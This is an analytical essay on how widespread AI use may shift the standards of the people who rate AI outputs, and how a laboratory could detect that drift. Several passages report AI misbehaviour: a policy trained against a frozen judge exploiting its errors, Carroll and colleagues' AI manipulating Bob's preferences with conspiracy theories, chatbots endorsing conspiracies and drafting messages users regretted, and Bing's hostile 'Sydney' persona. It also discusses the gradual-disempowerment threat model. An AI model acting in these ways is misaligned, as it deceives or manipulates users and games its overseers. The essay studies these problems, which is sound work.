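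Better detectors could help filter newer text. In the same study, AI detectors did about as well on stories from after the detectors' training ended as on fiction in general. But according to the study of PNAS abstracts, screening becomes less effective as new models replace old ones. Even a perfect detector would only show who wrote a text, not whether AI had influenced the writer's standards.

### Language models with a cutoff date

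A language model trained on an archive can answer questions the archive doesn't cover. A laboratory could give such a model its old rule against "manipulative" advice, ask it many times whether the cheerful reply breaks the rule, and compare the answers with those of today's staff.

The model must never have seen later text, because telling a current model to answer as if it were 2021 does not reliably remove what it has learned since (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, *Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on dated text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford built Talkie (*Introducing talkie*, 2026); Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026); and Yan, Tang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of twelve years (*DatedGPT*, 2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a Polish model based on text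 from before 1918 and also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models by a team of economic historians.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (a rough measure of size) | Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
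| DatedGPT | Every year from 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion each |

There is some evidence that these models preserve old meanings. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on words that changed meaning as Britain industrialized and found that it could produce both the earlier senses and the industrial ones. They call this a preliminary exploration.

Later text can still leak in. TypewriterLM's answers showed traces of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues attributed both errors to their filter, which dated long-running periodicals by the year the series began and so let through volumes from decades later. Talkie has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues also found that AI transcription tools sometimes insert modern facts into old documents.

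Leaks of later facts seem to be rare. In Luo and colleagues' test of 1,744 historical events, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. But even the best model, Talkie, got the year and details right for only 34.5% of the events before its cutoff. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could leak too, and that these leaks are harder to detect than leaks of fact.

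Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned Talkie on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but then used a current Claude model to judge its answers during further training. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically, and a smaller version answered in listicles after the training. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by allowing only answers whose words, apart from basic ones such as "the", came from a historical passage.

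Models of this kind reproduce the prejudices of their sources. A 2026 report in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia*, describes an analysis by three researchers who found serious historical distortions in Talkie. The headline calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist. The sources are also a narrow sample of their time. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and Luo and colleagues say the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

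To study drift caused by chatbots, a laboratory would need a model with a cutoff of about 2021, not 1930. Some of the DatedGPT models are old enough, but they are small. On a test of simple, checkable instructions, the ones whose scores Yan and colleagues highlight met all the requirements of only about 35% of prompts, so they would interpret a guideline unreliably. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which describes a similar series starting in 1999, accepts that a time limit inevitably reduces ability. Larger models may narrow the gap, since Levine and colleagues estimate that there is enough historical English text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

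A larger model wouldn't help with cases that did not exist before the cutoff. When Yan and colleagues asked a model trained on data from before 2024 about Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic released in 2025, it made up an answer. A 2021 model might do the same if asked about AI agents.

People today also write the questions and choose among the answers. Yakura and colleagues asked Talkie for moral verdicts on questions based on old opinion polls, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. They picked 12 questions from about 420, sampled several answers to each, and kept one that was coherent, concise and understandable in present-day words. These choices were reasonable for studying how the answers affected 240 people living now. But they warn that such choices can create the contrast between past and present that a study then reports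 as a finding. They also say that a model's answers don't establish what people of the period believed.

After trying to predict Talkie's verdicts, participants lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being good from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. With a current model, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. A review committee that reacted the same way might trust the old verdicts less after consulting a dated model.

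### AI judges that nobody updates

A laboratory can also preserve its standard in an AI judge. It trains a model on the first overseers' scores, then stores the model, its instructions and the software that runs it, and never updates them. The laboratory needs its own copy because a company hosting a model can change how it runs even a fixed version. Each year the judge and the current overseers score the same new answers. Unlike a stored case, the judge can score answers written after the laboratory created it.

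A frozen judge also keeps its errors. Suppose it scores long answers correctly but short ones a point too low. In the first year, 20% of the AI's answers are short, so the judge's average is 0.2 points too low, and the laboratory corrects for this by adding 0.2 points. Ten years later, 70% of answers are short and the judge's average is 0.7 points too low, so the same correction leaves it half a point too low. Compared with the judge, the overseers now seem to have become half a point more lenient, although their standard hasn't changed.

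If the laboratory knew that answer length caused this error, it could remove the error by comparing short answers only with other short answers. Retesting the unchanged judge on the same old cases would give the same result every year, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. The judge's errors on new kinds of answer show up only when people check those answers, and by then those people's standards may have drifted.

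The laboratory should not use the judge to train an AI, because the AI would learn to exploit the judge's errors and get high scores without giving better answers. A judge created today would also preserve today's standard, including any drift that had already affected the overseers whose scores it learned from.

### Written principles with decided cases

The meaning of a written principle can change even if its wording stays the same. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that most research on aligning AI does not study how readers differ in interpreting written rules, although legal scholars have studied this for decades. In 1987, the legal scholar William Eskridge argued that courts should interpret statutes "dynamically", in light of present conditions. If overseers interpreted a laboratory's guideline this way, its meaning would change as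 the culture changed.

Decided cases limit how far the meaning can move. The guideline could include two cases that differ in one respect. In the first, the man waits until the weekend to tell his wife, and the original overseers approve. In the second, he also waits but tells her in the meantime that work is going well. They reject this as manipulative, although he only wants to spare her worry. A later reader with a narrower idea of "manipulative" will see that the original overseers used the word more broadly, even if the reader disagrees with them.

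Before filing the guideline, the laboratory could give it to several people and AI models, ask them to judge cases it doesn't mention, and add decided cases wherever their answers differ. This would expose existing ambiguities, but not those created by later changes in the language.

Decided cases help less the more a new case differs from all of them. If an AI assistant answers the wife's messages itself, without the man reading them, a later overseer has to decide whether that is more like waiting until the weekend or more like telling her that work is going well. The overseer will make that comparison using their own current sense of which differences matter.

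## Can anything outside the shared culture serve as an anchor?

Outcomes can anchor the factual part of an overseer's judgment, because whether a forecast came true or a patient recovered doesn't depend on what people currently find acceptable. They don't settle the part that concerns values. For that part, a laboratory can compare people whom AI has influenced to different degrees, but this reveals only some of the shared drift. It can also combine methods with different weaknesses and set a limit in advance on how far its standard may move without a review.

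The four tests for old records give these results:

| Reference | Stays still? | Readable without present-day judgment? | Bears on overseers' judgments? | Precise enough? | What it could protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable outcomes | Yes, if their definitions do | Mostly | Only the factual part | For common outcomes | Approval of advice that rests on predictions |
| Groups that use AI to different degrees | No, but they move by different amounts | The scores are, the causes aren't | Yes | Only with large groups | Judgments that daily use of AI affects |
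| Places, languages and dates with less AI | Only until AI arrives | Partly, because cases need translating | Loosely | Rarely | Early warning of wide cultural change |
| Several different methods | Some may | Partly | Yes | Better than one alone | Against mistaking a flaw in one method for drift |
| Limits set in advance | Yes, unless someone amends them | Yes | Through the cases they cover | As precise as the scores | Decisions about when to stop and review |

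### Splitting a verdict

Some outcomes can be assessed with almost no human judgment. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof, gives the same answer in any culture, although a person still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Deaths and financial losses are nearly as reliable as anchors. Injuries are less reliable because people can change their minds about what counts as an injury.

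"This advice is acceptable" is not checkable as it stands, but parts of it are. In the job-loss case, the verdict depends on at least five questions:

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Will he find a job within three months? | Asking him three months later |
| Will his wife find out before he tells her? | Asking both of them |
| Will they spend money they should have saved? | Comparing them with couples who talked at once |
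| Will she trust him less a year later? | Asking her |
| How much does sparing her worry count against her right to know? | No outcome |

*Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, argues that people who don't handle uncertainty with explicit methods mix questions of fact with questions of value, which causes unnecessary disputes. An overseer who gives a single score has the same problem.

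Suppose the first overseers thought that half the wives would find out within three months, and gave the advice a 4. Ten years later, overseers think only 20% would, and give it a 6. The laboratory contacts 200 users who received this advice and agreed to a follow-up, and learns that 96 of the wives (48%) had found out.

It can then score the forecasts. A common measure is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The first overseers' forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and the later overseers' forecast of 20% scores 0.33, so the later overseers are worse at predicting this harm.

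The laboratory tells the current overseers about the 48% and asks them to score the advice again. If the average falls from 6 to 5, about one point of the two-point rise came from a mistaken belief. The other point may come from a change in values or from another factual belief that nobody checked. If the follow-up had instead found that only 20% of wives now find out, the current overseers would have been right that the world had changed, and the part of the rise due to that belief would not have been drift.

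Outcomes have practical limits too. They arrive late, serious harms are rare, and people who agree to a follow-up may differ from those who don't.

### When ratings and outcomes disagree

In October 2023 the petition website Change.org gave everyone in the United States, Great Britain and Canada an AI tool for drafting petitions. Australians got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses this gap to measure the tool's effect. Independent raters scored petitions from people with access to the tool about 0.9 standard deviations higher for writing quality and persuasiveness, but those petitions did not attract more signatures or comments. Highly rated petitions had tended to succeed before the tool arrived, but afterwards the link between ratings and success weakened or reversed.

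A website that relied on raters would have counted the tool as a success. But signatures are not a fully independent anchor, because signers belong to the same culture as the raters. Signers may have suspected that AI wrote the petitions, or the writers may have promoted petitions less when they hadn't written them themselves.

Medical outcomes depend less on opinion. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to Nairobi clinics, where some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed the records found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, and one of the AI models that also reviewed them found 22% fewer. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could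 easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for the clinics or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

Clinicians also learned to avoid the tool's most serious warnings. The share of visits that initially triggered one fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so the clinicians moved towards the tool's standard. Reviewing physicians can judge whether that was an improvement only if AI hasn't shifted their own standard in the same way. Patients' recovery doesn't depend on the reviewers' standard, but it is much harder to measure. For an even chance of confirming a difference between 3.8% and 4.3%, researchers would need answers from about 12,400 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

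Outcomes could also improve the ratings that train AI. *RLHS (2025)* points out that users of advice chatbots usually give feedback immediately, which rewards a chatbot for making them too optimistic. It proposes simulating what happens after the user acts on the advice and collecting the feedback then. A simulation can contain its builders' mistaken expectations, so the laboratory would still need to check it against real outcomes.

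### Estimating the drift from different amounts of use

Values have no follow-up call, so a laboratory has to study people instead. Suppose it has three groups of overseers, who use AI for 20%, 50% and 80% of their work, and has them rescore old cases. Since the first year, their average scores have risen by 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 points. Each extra 10 percentage points of use goes with an extra 0.05 points, so the three groups lie on a line:

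shift = 0.20 + 0.005 × (percentage of work done with AI)

At zero use, the line gives a change of 0.20. Some or all of this could be AI's indirect influence, because people who never use AI still hear from friends and colleagues who do. Some or all of it could also have happened without AI, perhaps because views of marriage were changing anyway. The data can't separate the two because the groups' scores would be identical either way.

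The laboratory can still work out a range. If the change unrelated to AI was between 0 and 0.20 points, AI accounts for between 0.40 and 0.60 points of the heaviest users' shift. If society was becoming stricter for reasons unrelated to AI, AI's contribution was more than 0.60. Anderson and colleagues face the same ambiguity with chatbot words in podcasts.

The 0.20 estimate is also noisy. With 200 people in each group on each occasion, and the same spread of scores as in the earlier examples, its standard error is about 0.20. Reducing that to 0.10 would take about 775 people per group on each occasion.

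The line may not be straight. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes an experiment in which each person talked to one of five versions of a model, ranging from cold and formal to very keen on a relationship. Moderately warm versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, and the warmest did worse. The experiment varied the AI's manner, not the amount of use, but the effect of the amount could also be uneven. If a little use has most of the effect, the true shift might rise steeply from 0.05 at zero use to 0.30 at 20%, and a straight line through the three groups would miss this.

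Percentage of work may also be the wrong measure of exposure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. The effect was larger for people who had held their accounts longer, but it did not vary with daily time spent using AI. If moral standards behave similarly, a laboratory should count years of use as well as hours. Someone who has used AI for 20% of their work for four years has had the same total exposure as someone who has used it for 80% for one year.

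People also choose how much to use AI, and enthusiasts may have been growing more lenient for other reasons. Random assignment removes this problem, but only among people who agree to take part. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people and accepted only those willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, who were probably not the people most attached to it. Even with a browser extension blocking 36 AI services, only 81% of those who finished the two weeks had fully complied.

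Taking AI away doesn't return people to an unexposed state. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, cites research on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when the assistant went down. If AI has shifted an overseer's standard, that shift might persist in the same way. The laboratory would then see no change during the abstinence and might wrongly conclude that AI had never shifted the standard. Some of Zhao's participants also asked relatives and colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, so they may still have been exposed to AI indirectly.

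A better study would assign newly hired overseers to different amounts of AI use from their first day and follow them for years. This would give a fair estimate of the slope, at least for use at work. It would not explain the 0.20, because all the groups would live among the same AI users.

### Natural experiments

Sometimes AI reaches different places at different times for reasons unrelated to the people there. Researchers can use these differences in timing as natural experiments.

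Italy blocked ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023. *Beyond Code (2025)* estimates that software developers' productivity there fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban began. The effect on people who lost access was probably larger, because others got around the block. If a third of the developers did so, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 13% among the rest. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology (2023)* also found a short-lived drop in output, and attributes the recovery to Italians getting around the ban.

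A formal ban is a poor sign that people are unexposed to AI. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for ChatGPT's typical vocabulary in scientific papers posted online before peer review. They found more use in countries where OpenAI prohibited access, such as China, than in countries where it was allowed. Scientists may be unusually determined users, but a laboratory that chose scientists in the prohibited countries as an unexposed comparison group would have picked the more exposed group.

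Outages are another kind of accident, and Wu compiled a registry of 5,868 of them, including 709 that affected developers and lasted between one hour and a day. When AI services failed for eight hours, about a third fewer operators released new automated trading programs that day, while the programs already running kept trading. A laboratory could check whether its overseers' scores change during outages. That would show how much they rely on an assistant while judging, but a day is too short to reveal what years of use have done to their standards.

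Natural experiments also differ in which part of AI's influence they can detect. The delay in Australia isolated the effect of Change.org's own tool. Corpus and colleagues assumed that people in all the countries used other AI equally, so any effect of ChatGPT on English-speaking culture as a whole cancelled out of their comparison. A before-and-after comparison does include AI's indirect influence, because everyone becomes exposed at about the same time, but it also includes everything else that changed around then.

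Yakura and colleagues reduced that second problem by testing false release dates. They repeated their analysis of chatbot words in podcasts for 28 earlier months, using windows that ended before ChatGPT came out, and found essentially no upturn. The upturn appeared only when the window reached the real launch. A slow earlier trend is therefore an unlikely explanation, although another event in the same months could still be responsible. The method needs years of monthly data from before the change, which podcasts provided but few organizations have for moral judgments.

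Researchers can also compare activities that AI affects to different degrees. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University (2026)* compares courses where students could easily substitute AI for their own ability with courses where they couldn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. But instructors changed their policies and grading over the same period, and grades are human judgments. A study of overseers that compared types of case would have the same difficulty, since the standard for every type might be changing.

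### People and communities with little exposure

Non-users tend to be older and less interested in AI than overseers, and many distrust it. In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 45% of American non-users said doubts about chatbots' accuracy were a major reason they don't use them.

People have different reasons for not using AI. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides (2025)* divides Italian non-users into 151 people who didn't know about chatbots or couldn't use them and 222 who had decided against them. A laboratory could recruit from both groups. If both groups' standards stayed the same while the overseers' rose, dislike of AI would be a less likely explanation for the difference, because only the second group had rejected it.

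Language is a more promising source of differences in exposure to AI, because people don't choose their first language based on their views of AI. Models tend to work less well in languages with little text to train on. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries (2025)* estimates how much this weaker performance affects the share of people who use AI, after adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age. The difference may not last, since *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide (2026)* cites evidence that AI use grew sharply in poorer countries within a year, probably in large part because models had become better at more languages.

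The laboratory could ask people in ten communities that have not yet adopted AI to score its cases now, and again every year as AI arrives. If each community's scores began to rise soon after it adopted AI, and the adoption dates were years apart, any other cause would have to have reached each community at about the same time as AI.

These communities would not represent the overseers. They might start with very different views on what spouses owe each other, and a word like "manipulative" may have no exact translation. The laboratory should therefore compare how much each group's views change rather than the views themselves. This comparison still assumes that the groups' views would have changed in the same way without AI. Corpus and colleagues could check this assumption against 65 weeks of petitions from before the tool, but a laboratory starting now would have no such record for communities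 that AI has already reached.

The laboratory can pay people to score cases, but it shouldn't pay a whole community to stay without AI, since the clinicians in Nairobi who worked without the tool made more mistakes. Individuals who agree to abstain must be free to stop. Those who miss AI most will probably stop first, leaving a less typical panel each year. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable! (2026)* used diaries to study how knowledge workers experienced withdrawal from AI, and the laboratory could also use diaries to learn why people leave.

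### Methods that fail in different ways

Old cases can mislead if their meaning has changed, follow-ups if the wrong people answer, and distant communities if the translation is poor. Suppose sealed old cases show that overseers have become more lenient, follow-ups show that they now underestimate how often wives find out, and communities become more lenient soon after adopting AI. None of these flaws alone would explain all three results.

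That holds only if the three methods don't share a weakness. If the same team chose all the cases and analyzed all the data, one mistake could affect every method. Having an outside institution run one of them would reduce this risk.

Analyses that look different can also share an assumption. Corpus and colleagues repeated their comparison with New Zealand and India as extra reference countries, and the results agreed, but both versions assumed that general AI use was similar everywhere. Their check on 4,611 returning writers is more independent because it compares people's first and second petitions and needs no reference country. Writers who gained access to the tool between the two wrote petitions that were 39% longer and had lower odds of attracting a comment.

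Yakura and colleagues combined methods with different weaknesses. Podcasts show spontaneous speech, but other events could have influenced it. Academic talks on YouTube showed the same pattern, though speakers may have read from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write. A laboratory experiment ruled out both problems but lasted only minutes. Nobody has yet assembled a similar set of methods for studying overseers. The methods will sometimes give different results, as the experiments that now define the kilogram do, and comparing the results can show which method is at fault.

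### Limits set in advance

A laboratory can also decide today what it will do if its standard moves. For example, it could commit that if the average score on sealed first-year cases rises or falls more than 1 point from its original value, it will stop training on new ratings until outside reviewers have reported.

Because the rule measures change since a fixed date, it also detects drift that builds up in small steps. Overseers who drift by 0.2 points a year would reach the limit in about year five. A tighter limit of 0.3 would catch them sooner, but with a standard error of 0.15 it would also give a false alarm in about one year in twenty. Rankings can change without moving the average, so the laboratory would need a separate limit for them, such as a review if more than 10 of 100 stored pairs switch order.

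The laboratory should set its limits on score drift before it knows which way scores will move. People who have already watched the average rise from 4 to 6, and who agree with the 6, will find good reasons to set the limit at 2.5, which allows that rise. The limits should also cover drift in both directions, since voters on Chatbot Arena became stricter and a limit on leniency alone would have missed the change.

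No published study seems to have tested such limits on overseers. The closest established practice is preregistration, in which researchers file their analysis plan before seeing the results. They may depart from the plan, but they have to say so. Zhao and colleagues list three departures, including a change of statistical model, and report that an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar estimates. A laboratory that changed its limit could likewise publish what the old limit would have required.

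The limit is only as reliable as the sealed cases behind it, and it doesn't cover judgments those cases leave out. Crossing it should trigger a review rather than force the laboratory back to the old standard, because a review does little harm if the change turns out to be an improvement.

Who can change the limit matters as much as its size. If managers can raise it whenever it becomes inconvenient, it will move with the drift. If nobody can, the laboratory may have to keep cases that new laws or medical findings have made obsolete. An outside body could have the power instead, but its members live in the same culture and may find the same changes reasonable.

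A delay would help more than a careful choice of members. Amendments could take effect two years after the vote and never apply to a breach that has already happened, so that nobody could loosen the rule to escape a review. The laboratory should also compare every amendment with the original limit. Otherwise the limit could rise from 1.0 to 1.2 and then to 1.4, with each increase looking small next to the previous limit.

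## How can a shared corruption be told from a shared improvement?

No single test can distinguish a shared corruption from a shared improvement, because the drift looks the same in both cases. Overseers who now rate the job-loss advice 6 instead of 4 may have started to overlook the wife's interests, or they may have corrected a standard that was too strict. Some tests can make one explanation more likely, but people disagree about which to presume in the meantime.

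### Can a culture notice its own corruption?

People judge changes in their culture by values they learned from it. If AI alters those values, the result may not feel like a loss to anyone.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that some of these changes will be harmful. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in each. It describes culture as a population of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, every idea has needed people to spread it, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. Once AI systems can create, choose and pass on ideas, an idea could spread because AI handles it easily, even if it harms people.

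People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but they may not notice a cultural loss, because the same culture shaped what they would miss. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) calls this the reflexivity problem. Boycotts, public consultations and elections depend on people objecting, so Sahoo wants regulators to approve new kinds of cultural AI before companies release them.

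But people would also be silent if nothing were wrong. Every successful change in values, good or bad, leaves people who don't miss the old ones. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that researchers can still study how cultural patterns affect people's welfare, even if culture largely determines what people want. In the job-loss case, researchers could compare the savings and health of couples who talked at once with those of couples who waited. But welfare also includes things like trust and freedom, and cultures disagree about how much these matter. Kulveit and colleagues note that many past cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

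Sahoo's own measure of cultural diversity has a shifting baseline. It divides the variety of AI-made culture by the variety of human-made culture and caps the result at 1. If AI culture scores 2 for variety and human culture scores 4, the index is 0.5. If AI then makes human culture more uniform and human culture's score falls to 2, the index rises to its maximum of 1, even though AI culture is no more varied than before. Sahoo acknowledges that regulators would have to recalibrate the index if this happened.

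### Should AI follow changing norms?

Norms have always changed, and many people think AI should keep up with them. On this view, an AI that holds people to old values also does harm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes norms as conventions that help people with different aims live together. These conventions are often arbitrary and vary with time and place. How soon a man should tell his wife that he has lost his job, for example, may depend on the society they live in.

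Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of what happens when AI doesn't keep up. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, and represented each person's values as a point in a space with 60 dimensions. Another point, the "environment", marks the values that work best in current conditions, and it moves as conditions change. At each step, four things move a person's values:

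- random exploration
- the average values of the person's neighbours
- experience, which pulls them towards the environment
- the assistant, which pulls them towards its own picture of their values

The assistant's picture is a running average of what the person valued in the past, so it is always slightly out of date. For one person in a steadily changing environment, values end up behind the environment by

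lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

Here v is the speed at which the environment moves, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture, and w is how fast the person learns from experience. With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40v, twice the 20v it would be without the assistant's pull.

People in the model don't notice that their assistant is holding them back. The distance between a person and their assistant settles at v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. The assistant therefore seems to fit them equally well however far it has held them back, and they keep using it.

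If institutions also follow public opinion, norms change more slowly across society, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. If institutions move towards the average person's values as fast as people learn from experience, then without the assistants' pull, norms would change at half the speed at which outside conditions push them. With the pull, they would change at a third of that speed. The proposed remedy is an assistant that pulls less when its user falls behind.

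The model assumes that the environment is moving in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not distinguish between adaptive and harmful drift". If the environment were a society abandoning human rights, the assistant's pull toward the past would protect people, and the remedy would remove that protection. Leibo and colleagues also note that shared norms can stabilize bad behaviour. The model therefore shows that an AI tied to the past can slow moral change, but not whether slowing a particular change is good.

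### What would a fixed standard have preserved?

A fixed standard can preserve a moral error. In 1958, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people and 94% disapproved. In 2021, 94% approved, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021).

Suppose a laboratory had built an AI adviser in 1958, with overseers who judged as the public did. They would have approved advice telling a couple not to marry. If the laboratory had trained every later adviser on that same standard, its advisers would still have been giving this advice in 2021.

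Using the old standard only to trigger a review would avoid this, but only if the reviewers judged well. By 1968, approval had reached 20%, enough to trigger a review under most limits. But 73% of Americans still disapproved, so a typical committee would probably have decided that the overseers who had changed their minds were wrong.

Near-universal approval of interracial marriage among Americans today doesn't prove that the change in attitudes was an improvement, since a complete corruption would be just as popular. The old polls are better evidence. In 1968, only 17% of white Americans approved, but 56% of Black Americans did, so the later standard already had majority support in a group that the old one was used to exclude. A laboratory that finds its standard drifting could likewise check whether the people who bore the consequences of the old standard had objected to it all along.

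Many people also changed their minds. Nearly everyone over 50 in 2021 was an adult in 1991, when no age group's approval was above 64%. By 2021, 91% of people over 50 approved, so the deaths of older people can't explain the whole rise. Those who changed had held both views and preferred the later one. That is some evidence of improvement, although converts to a harmful ideology could also say they prefer their later view.

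Even this long series changed the wording of its question. Gallup's *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll, 2007) lists three versions: "white and colored people" in 1958, "whites and non-whites" from 1968 to 1978, and "blacks and whites" after that. Repeating the 1958 wording today would be offensive and might change the answers.

### When deployment changes the target

If people grow used to AI systems acting without permission, a system that does so might get better ratings than it did before, though its behaviour is the same. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this performative target shift. An AI system's actions may change the values by which people later judge it, so developers can't treat those values as a fixed target.

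*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an example. At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, but seeing them once makes him want to see more. The first showing scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. An AI that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, judged at each step by the preferences he has then, will always show him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead.

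Bob's original self would want the AI never to do this, and his later self would want it always to. Most readers will side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could describe a tutor giving books to a reluctant child, who then comes to love reading, and most people would side with the later child. The mathematics doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences the AI should serve, and find serious flaws in all of them. Four illustrate the problem:

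| The AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at the start | It keeps people as they were, including a Bob who started out believing in conspiracies |
| The person's preferences at the end | It gains by changing people into someone easier to please |
| The preferences the person would have had without AI | It can't help people become better than they would have been alone |
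| Every version of the person, compared with doing nothing | It may never be allowed to do anything |

A laboratory choosing between its first overseers and its current ones has the same problem, but with many people instead of one. Once AI is everywhere, nobody can observe the values people would have had without it, although those values would be an attractive standard to judge by.

Some changes can still be better than others. Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. Parents and teachers change children's values all the time, and we can often tell good teaching from indoctrination.

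### What makes a change in values legitimate?

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values naturally change, sometimes legitimately and sometimes not, and that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. This rules out both keeping the first-year standard forever and accepting whatever people come to think.

One way to tell a shared corruption from a shared improvement is by how the change happened, whatever the new values are. Suppose two overseers' scores both rise from 4 to 6. One overseer read arguments on both sides, discussed them with colleagues, and could have stopped or changed her mind at any point. The other used an assistant that praised him whenever he approved a comforting omission. His change seems less legitimate than hers because he had little control over it.

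However, control is a matter of degree. Nobody chooses the culture they grow up in, and a recruit who has used AI since childhood never had an earlier standard to compare with the new one. It is also unclear what control means for a whole society, where most people have little say in how norms change.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks at whether a judgment fits the person's deeper values, the principles that guide them across many situations. An overseer who cares about honesty but approves a lie because an AI made it sound kind has judged against her own values. This test works only if her deeper values haven't changed. If ten years of AI use have also made her care less about honesty, the approval fits her values and the test misses the corruption.

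The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose work Tomašev and colleagues discuss, proposes that people whose values change should give some weight to their past, present and expected future values. With equal weights, a past score of 4 and a present score of 6 would give 5. But the scores give no reason to make the weights equal, and including future values lets AI affect the answer by influencing what people will want.

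### Four tests and how they can fail

A laboratory could try four practical tests. Each can pass a corruption or fail an improvement.

**Would the earlier judges have recognised the reasons?** The laboratory asks current overseers to defend the 6 using only reasons the first overseers would have considered relevant. Some improvements pass this test. For example, the Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967 by relying on the guarantee of equal protection, which had been in the Constitution since 1868.

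But Virginia had defended its ban by arguing that it punished both spouses equally, so both sides appealed to equal treatment. Corrupted overseers could also easily find acceptable reasons, since a chatbot can write a fluent defence of the 6 in the first guideline's own terms. And an improvement can rest on a concern that earlier judges did not have. For example, someone who argued that animals' pain matters would not have persuaded people who believed that animals felt none.

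A shared change is more likely to be corruption if its size depends on which AI model people use. Suppose the standards of overseers who use one assistant have shifted by 2 points, and those of overseers who use another by half a point. If the groups were otherwise alike, 1.5 points of the larger shift probably came from the choice of assistant, which is a poor reason to change a moral standard.

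The remaining half-point could be an improvement or a quirk that both assistants share. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character. Users posted the conversations online, and these entered later models' training text. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The three chatbots that moved people towards personal values may also share a quirk.

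The test can also reject a good change. If one assistant were unusually good at asking how advice would look to the wife, its users' scores would reflect that peculiarity and be better because of it.

**Does the change survive a period without AI?** If people drop a judgment soon after they stop using AI, they may never have really held it. In an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Sharma and colleagues found a group of about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

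In another group of about 50 cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories after the AI endorsed them, and most still believed them when the conversation ended. A lasting change can therefore be a corruption, but it can also be an improvement. In an experiment that Tomašev and colleagues cite, short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. A good change may also fade if it depends on reminders. For example, overseers might consider the wife's side only while an assistant prompts them to.

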